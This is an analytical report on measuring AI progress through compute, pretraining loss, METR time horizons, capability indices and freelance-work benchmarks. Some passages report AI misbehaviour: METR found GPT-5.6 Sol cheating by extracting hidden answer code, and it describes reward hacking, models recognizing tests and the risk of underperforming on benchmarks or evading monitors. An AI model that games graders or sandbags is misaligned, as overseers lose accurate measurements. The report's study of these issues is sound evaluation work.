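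The benefit of RL can also depend on how much inference a user runs. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. RL often improved the first attempt but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once, especially in mathematics. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the first-attempt score from 4% to 10% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A comparison based on single attempts can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of RL for someone who can make many attempts.

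### Three axes instead of one

Pretraining, RL and inference have different units, limits and ways of paying.

| Axis | What to count | When the cost falls | What sets the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | FLOP per model | Once | Power, chips, text and budgets |
| RL | FLOP per model for attempts, grading and updates | Once | The same chips and budgets, suitable tasks, and the method's ceiling |
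| Inference | Tokens, FLOP or dollars per task | At every use | The value of the answer, and the point where longer reasoning stops helping |

Pretraining and RL draw on the same chips, so the endpoint for each depends on how much compute goes to the other. If the largest possible run is 2e29 FLOP, a developer can come close to that limit in pretraining or in RL, but not in both.

A total for RL compute can hide important differences in how that compute is used. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that the same total could go toward a larger model, more attempts, more updates or more careful grading. RL's share of training also depends on the unit. Chips run far below peak speed while a model writes its attempts, so RL takes up a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP. This may help explain a discrepancy in estimates of Grok 4's compute. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3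 and used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, its total should be nearly twice Grok 3's, but Epoch AI's estimates for the two models differ by less than a tenth. xAI's chart may have shown chip time rather than FLOP, or Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 may be too low.

Inference can also be part of training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* distinguishes long reasoning for users from long reasoning inside post-training. For example, a developer can let a model think at length and train its successor on the best results. That compute is part of the successor's development, even though the chips did the same work as when they serve customers. FLOP per second is an incomplete measure of hardware's inference capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index, published in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

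The three axes are hard to combine into one number because the conversion rates between them vary. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. To score 70%, models trained with around 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 1e25 FLOP needed 111,000. The paper gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders. The gap in operations is probably even smaller, because smaller models use fewer operations per token.

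The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding test, but less than the smaller one on a test of customer-service tasks. On every benchmark, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, though that number has generally grown over time. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any inference budget, so extra inference can replace only part of the training.

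### Paying once or at every use

RL can remain a good investment after it uses as much compute as pretraining, if enough people use the model. Suppose half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to serving users, as about half of its compute did in 2025. Tripling the length of every answer would add $50 billion a year. By Ord's rule, ten times as much RL would bring the same improvement. If GPT-6 Astra cost $1 billion, half of it for RL, the extra RL would add a one-time cost of $4.5 billion.

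The next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $45 billion, nearly as much as a year of longer answers. The run would need about 4.5e28 FLOP, almost eight times what all of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could supply in 100 days. For a company with that many users, RL would stop being cheap about one order of magnitude after it matched pretraining, which is within the range Ord gave in November 2025. A company with few users would reach that point earlier.

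Inference costs also limit how widely a developer can offer its best model. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if performance depends on long reasoning, the same chips can run fewer copies of the model at once, and the first human-level systems may be very expensive to use.

### How a catch-up can look like a faster trend

A temporary surge in RL compute can look like a lasting acceleration in progress. Suppose pretraining compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and RL compute grows tenfold every four months, or 3 orders of magnitude a year. By Ord's conversion, that RL growth is equivalent to one more order of magnitude of pretraining a year. The total is then 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, 2.4 times the rate from pretraining alone.

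If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it catches up after about ten months. After that, it can grow little faster than the whole training budget. If both grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, progress falls to about 0.9. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first ten months would therefore predict nearly twice as much progress as actually followed.

The speedup in this example resembles the measured one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then progress two to three times as fast on three of four measures. But more RL, more inference and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. The faster pace has also lasted more than two years, much longer than the ten months in the example. The catch-up could last longer if RL began from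 a much lower base. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by late 2025, which would take two years at a tenfold increase every four months.

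## Is pretraining loss a better measure than compute?

Pretraining loss tracks the quality of a company's base models better than compute does, because it falls whether a developer adds compute, improves the data or finds better methods. It is less useful for judging how much progress remains, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. It also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which made OpenAI's models far more capable between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. Loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early that year as it had before.

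### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI reports pretraining loss under the name log-perplexity. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, and the loss is its natural logarithm. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 to 2.1. These losses are much lower than those usually seen on web text because OpenAI tests its models on computer code, which is more repetitive and easier to predict.

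A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to tokens it predicts are likely and long codes to unlikely ones. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) explains that training a model to lower its loss is equivalent to shortening the code needed to store the text. A million tokens would take up about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91, and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76.

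A larger model, more training text, cleaner data and a better design all lower the reducible loss (the part above the floor), so this one number measures their combined effect.

Raw compute figures leave out gains from better data and methods. Developers also measure loss directly, while most public compute figures are outside estimates. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thought loss was a much better basis for limits on AI than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

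### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Loss | Model | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
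| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | A model Pachocki does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | Expected next | Further major abilities that nobody can yet specify |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar run of discoveries as soon as 2027, which would lower the loss further.

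The essay acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone who correctly forecasts a loss of 0.69 still won't know what a model at that level can do. thezvi also questions how much of the breakthrough in mathematics the lower loss explains, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time.

### Why the fall sped up

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), plots the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI had published figures for 13 models, and the fit left out an unreleased internal one. The second line covers less than a year, so a few models determine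 its slope.

Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. Under the 2024 Chinchilla fit, increasing compute fivefold every year removes about 25% of the remaining reducible loss each year, so the loss falls by less each time. If the floor were 0.50, a developer starting at a loss of 0.91 would lower it by 0.10 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third. For the loss to fall by the same amount every year, effective compute would have to grow by a larger factor each year.

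By the same calculation, progress before 2026 looks surprisingly slow. The measured fall in loss of 0.022 a year is about a fifth of the 0.10 that the formula gives for the first year. Even if the floor were as high as 0.65, the formula would give 0.065, about three times the measured rate. The Chinchilla constants come from web text and may not fit code well, but a gap this large suggests that OpenAI's base models improved much less in those years than steady growth in compute would have allowed.

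One reason OpenAI didn't continue the old pattern of hundredfold increases in pretraining compute is that it had better uses for its chips. Transformer reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold increase would have occupied around half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". Reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains. Developers can also use better methods to make a model smaller and cheaper at the same loss, which a chart of loss doesn't show.

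gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post criticizing METR's note, argues that the acceleration was mostly a catch-up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, then solved its problems, applied the accumulated research and used the spare computing power for several larger runs. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four, so there was enough time. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat.

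OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. This is better evidence than an outsider's reconstruction because OpenAI knows what it changed, but the company gives no breakdown that others could check.

If the acceleration was mostly a catch-up, the average rate over a longer period is a better guide to the future than the rate since February 2026. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years after GPT-4, or 0.043 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 20 months, compared with five months at the rate since February 2026 and more than three years at the earlier rate.

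### Ability rose while loss stood still

In OpenAI's data, pretraining loss was a poor guide to progress during the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi points out that the two models had almost the same loss. OpenAI's models improved in that time almost entirely through post-training and the shift to reasoning.

METR's time horizons show how much the models improved. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could complete 4-minute tasks. Loss fell by 0.08 during that eightfold gain. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours, a further 90-fold gain, with hardly any change in loss. Time horizons are noisy, but no plausible error would remove a contrast that large.

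Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models. When Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December 2026, the post compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, collects the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
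| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The loss doesn't reflect this gain because companies measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Having the model reason for longer when it is used doesn't lower the loss either.

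GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Ranking by compute would probably also have put GPT-4.5 above o3, since OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest model. However, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, which also lacked reasoning training, and scores 10 points higher. Loss may be a reasonable guide to scores among models with similar post-training, though two models are too few to establish that.

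Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. If the same holds for leading models, the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 may bring more ability after reinforcement learning than the base models show on their own.

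The speed at which pretraining loss falls is still a poor guide to how fast overall ability is growing. METR's investigation at Anthropic concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's figure is sevenfold. The two companies may differ, but part of the gap comes from what each measure includes. The abilities of OpenAI's models had been rising throughout, but its loss was nearly flat before 2026, so any return to growth in pretraining would look dramatic.

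### Tokenizers and test texts

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Longer tokens carry more information and are harder to predict. If one company's tokens average four bytes of text and another's average five, a loss of 0.80 at the first company is worse than a loss of 0.90 at the second. Converting both to bits per byte removes the difference:

**Bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)**

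The first company's model needs 0.29 bits to encode each byte of text, and the second company's needs 0.26. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested using bits per byte to compare companies when Microsoft published the loss of one of its own models.

Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to test its model on OpenAI's code, so it did not need the conversion. In the statement thezvi quotes, Suleyman gives a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the only direct comparison between two companies so far. At the rate of improvement since February 2026, OpenAI would need about four and a half months to lower its loss from 0.819 to 0.76.

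Few companies will let rivals test models on their private code. A public test text can end up in training data, and a secret one requires trusting whoever runs the test. oaoage reports that Anthropic measured its losses on its own code, so its figures and OpenAI's aren't comparable, although the slopes are. The slopes still depend somewhat on the tokenizer. Dividing the same text into 10% fewer tokens makes every loss, and therefore the slope, about 11% larger, which is small compared with a sevenfold acceleration.

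Tokenizers could also distort OpenAI's own chart. thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 per old token. The loss would then have fallen by 0.05 between the two models instead of staying almost flat, and the later acceleration would look smaller. The switch to GPT-4o's tokenizer could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

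Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts it as possible, partly because OpenAI says the amount of held-out text is small. Random error from a small test should partly cancel out when every model predicts the same text, but a systematic bias would not. For example, if newer models trained on more code that resembled OpenAI's, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on other text.

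OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for older models. It did not report results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on this test because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities. It still chose code because its researchers now rely on this test more than any other to judge pretraining. Losses on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement in 2026 was general, but OpenAI has published the curve for only one.

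### Loss as a speed limit

OpenAI's essay proposes a use for loss beyond research. Developers would set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and agree not to cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also wants shared rules for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be in place by the time anyone first uses them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal doesn't set a first limit or a date. It also reports that Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low loss doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate.

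A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it accounts for better training methods. A company that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would stay under a compute limit but would still reach the loss limit. This matters more now that Anthropic has trained some of the most capable models with less than 1e26 FLOP.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's release of the data but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The most obvious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. As IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* points out, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies could also manipulate their reported loss once a limit depended on it. They could change the format of the test, or train on less text that resembled it, to report a higher loss for an equally capable model.

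Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's automated tests offer some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. IT之家 reports misalignment scores, where lower is better, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But larger models are better at recognizing tests, which may account for some of the difference. Lorica also warns that companies could spend a pause in pretraining looking for better ways to train.

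Anthropic would combine several measures instead. According to IT之家, these include benchmark scores taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies and waiting a while before using a new model to develop its successor. Benchmark scores would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but a company that wanted to stay under a limit could make its models underperform on them too.

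### The unknown floor

Calculating how much reducible loss remains requires knowing the floor. OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor for its test code, and different assumptions about it lead to very different answers. The last column of this table uses the 2024 Chinchilla fit to convert the next expected step into effective compute.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share removed | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
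|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% | 1.7 times as much |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% | 6 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 58% | 290 times |

A floor of zero would mean a perfect model could predict every token of the code with certainty, which OpenAI considers impossible. The floor must be below 0.68 for models to reach the range Pachocki expects. These bounds imply that OpenAI has removed between 16% and 65% of the reducible loss since GPT-4.

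The effective compute needed for the next step is even less certain. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take 0.8 orders of magnitude more effective compute if the floor is 0.50, and 2.5 if it is 0.65. The larger figure is almost the whole gap in raw compute between Grok 4 and a 2e29 FLOP run. These numbers would change if code has a different scaling exponent from web text, but with any exponent, a higher floor would mean the step takes more compute.

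The floor also affects how unusual 2026 looks. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a model starting at 0.90 would reach 0.744 after twelve months. With a floor of 0.50, that would take a 16-fold increase in effective compute, close to the 15-fold annual growth from compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold. OpenAI would just have returned to a normal pace after a slow period. With a floor of 0.65, the same fall would take a 240-fold increase, far beyond anything in the earlier record.

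OpenAI could try to estimate the floor by training models of different sizes and fitting a scaling law to their losses on the same code. The Chinchilla experiments suggest that the estimate would not be very precise. Two fits to those experiments gave floors that differ by 0.124, while OpenAI's loss has fallen by only 0.15 since GPT-4.

A flattening loss curve would not show how much progress remains either. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger gain in intelligence. A flat curve could also mean that a company has put its effort elsewhere, as OpenAI did before 2026. Loss can show how fast base models are improving on a given text, but it provides no endpoint for measuring the remaining progress. Researchers can estimate an endpoint for compute from supplies of power and chips, although it is uncertain by a factor of ten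 in either direction.

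## What do tests of ability say about the progress that remains?

Tests of ability measure finished models, so they include the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that pretraining loss doesn't reflect. They show fast progress but have no natural end point. The best models of late 2026 succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person a working week. If progress continues at a rate between the long-run average and the recent pace, models will reach the same success rate on month-long tasks between April and October 2027. That estimate applies to self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. Models do considerably worse on the messier work that people do inside companies.

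### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of a task, measured in human working time. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

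Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the results:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

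The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task set but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about a third. If that pattern held for shorter tasks, the success rate would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

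When models succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not need two hours to do the work. Even for tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

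### Where METR's tasks run out

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days. Progress has been faster since 2023. On the new task set, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. These rates depend on the choice of tasks, and the older set gave 165 days for the period since 2023.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with an estimate of 12 hours and a wide interval, from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since said that measurements above 16 hours on this task set are unreliable.

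Cheating made the problem worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
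| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, so the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by more than a year of progress at recent rates would.

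METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, near the fast end of METR's earlier interval.

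### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

Leading models outgrow most benchmarks within one to three years, so a single test can't track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests. Epoch AI assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once:

**Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

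A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, because the old tests are too easy for the 2026 model and the new ones are too hard for the 2023 model. Models released in between have taken both old and new tests, so their scores make it possible to place all the models on one scale. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. A model's score can change later even if that model isn't tested again, because new results change the estimates for the benchmarks.

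Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The overall score can hide differences between subjects. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164.

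When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, and this still seems to hold. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which implies 3.2 doublings, or about a ninefold increase. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes on the new task set, so GPT-6 Astra's would be about 33 hours, not far from a 40-hour working week.

### Has progress in ability sped up?

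In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress in AI capabilities had accelerated, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning coding benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date.

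A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured its error over the following six months, added one more result and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a few observations would change which curve performed best.

On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and a steeper one for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters little for the next few months but a great deal for longer forecasts, because a straight line keeps rising at the same rate while a hyperbola soon exceeds any target.

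Of the four measures, only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

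### Choosing a target

Neither scale has a top. The ECI has no maximum score, and a task can always be longer. METR has also considered an S-shaped curve that would level off, but the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would move the ceiling enormously. "Remaining progress" therefore has a meaning only after someone chooses a target:

**Time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)**

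If the target is one working month, or 167 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026, the target is 4.2 times the current horizon, or 2.1 doublings away. The table compares the recent doubling time with the long-run average of 196 days, or about 6.4 months. Its last row assumes the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

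| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 2.1 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| One working year, 50% success | 5.6 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working month, 80% success | 5.5 | April 2028 | August 2029 |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays reaching the month-long target by about a year at the faster rate and almost two years at the slower one. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual scoring rule spans a factor of eight. An interval that wide for GPT-6 Astra would correspond to three doublings, or nearly 11 months at the faster rate.

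Confirming that a model had reached the target would be expensive. METR typically gets about four human attempts at a task, and four attempts at a month-long task would cost about $100,000 at $150 an hour. METR also couldn't build a long task from many short ones, because it counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### Measures closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the human professionals did. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

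This scale ends at 100%, but the time needed to approach that score still depends on the assumed curve. The score would reach 90% in about 16 months if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in about 10 months if the odds of success kept multiplying by the same factor each month. A perfect score would mean that agents could match freelancers on these projects, which are only a small part of all paid work.

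METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which accounts for cost. Agents often make cheap progress on a problem and then get stuck, while people keep finding improvements. The expenditure horizon is the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than a person would for the same money, and above which it achieves less.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR used interviews with two of them and estimates by an AI model to calculate that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

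METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for chips and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

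These amounts are small next to the $250,000 of human work that METR estimates had gone into the contest. They also depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement is assumed to cost when people do the work. If it cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The experiment leaves out people working with AI, who might do better than either alone, and its models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

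If an agent remained better value than a person at every budget, the two curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. But nobody can tell from the dollar figures how far away that point is, because a horizon of $3,300 could grow gradually or become undefined with a single new model.

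### What these measures add to compute

METR's time horizon rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, from 3.6 minutes to 214 minutes. Training compute probably rose less than threefold, and that increase does not indicate how much more GPT-5 could do than GPT-4.

| Measure | Latest value | What it shows that compute doesn't | Where the scale ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About a working week | How long a task the finished model can handle | No top |
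| ECI | 166 | How models compare across many subjects | No top |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Whether the work is as good as a paid professional's | 100% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | Whether an agent is cheaper than a person | When agents are cheaper at every budget |

None of these measures shows why a model improved. A higher score could come from more compute, better methods, longer reasoning or practice on similar tasks, and these differ in how much room they have to grow.

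### Are the units equal?

Measuring remaining progress requires a scale on which each step represents the same gain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. A point on a benchmark can stand for a large or a small change in real ability, whereas a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in step with the ECI.

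On Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, Fable 5.2 is only two points ahead of Opus 5.5. By the rule that five points double the time horizon, that lead would lengthen it by about a third. But Fable 5.2 completed twice as large a share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index as Opus 5.5 did.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did.

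The correction mainly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4 and barely changes those for the strongest models. It matters more for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the current set should follow the same straight line. Models could reach month-long tasks sooner than the table above suggests if those tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, or far later if they are much more difficult.

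Agreement between ability scales is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the time horizon and most tests in the ECI use problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers train models on that kind of problem. Toby Ord made this point about METR's tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' scores. The same concern applies to METR's investigation at Anthropic, which relied on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

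### Tidy tasks and real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean an AI can do a professional's daily job. Its human testers start each task without background knowledge, much like a new hire, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

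Models also do worse when people judge the whole result. METR's *Notes* describes a study of model-written code that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it. In METR's November 2026 update, models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

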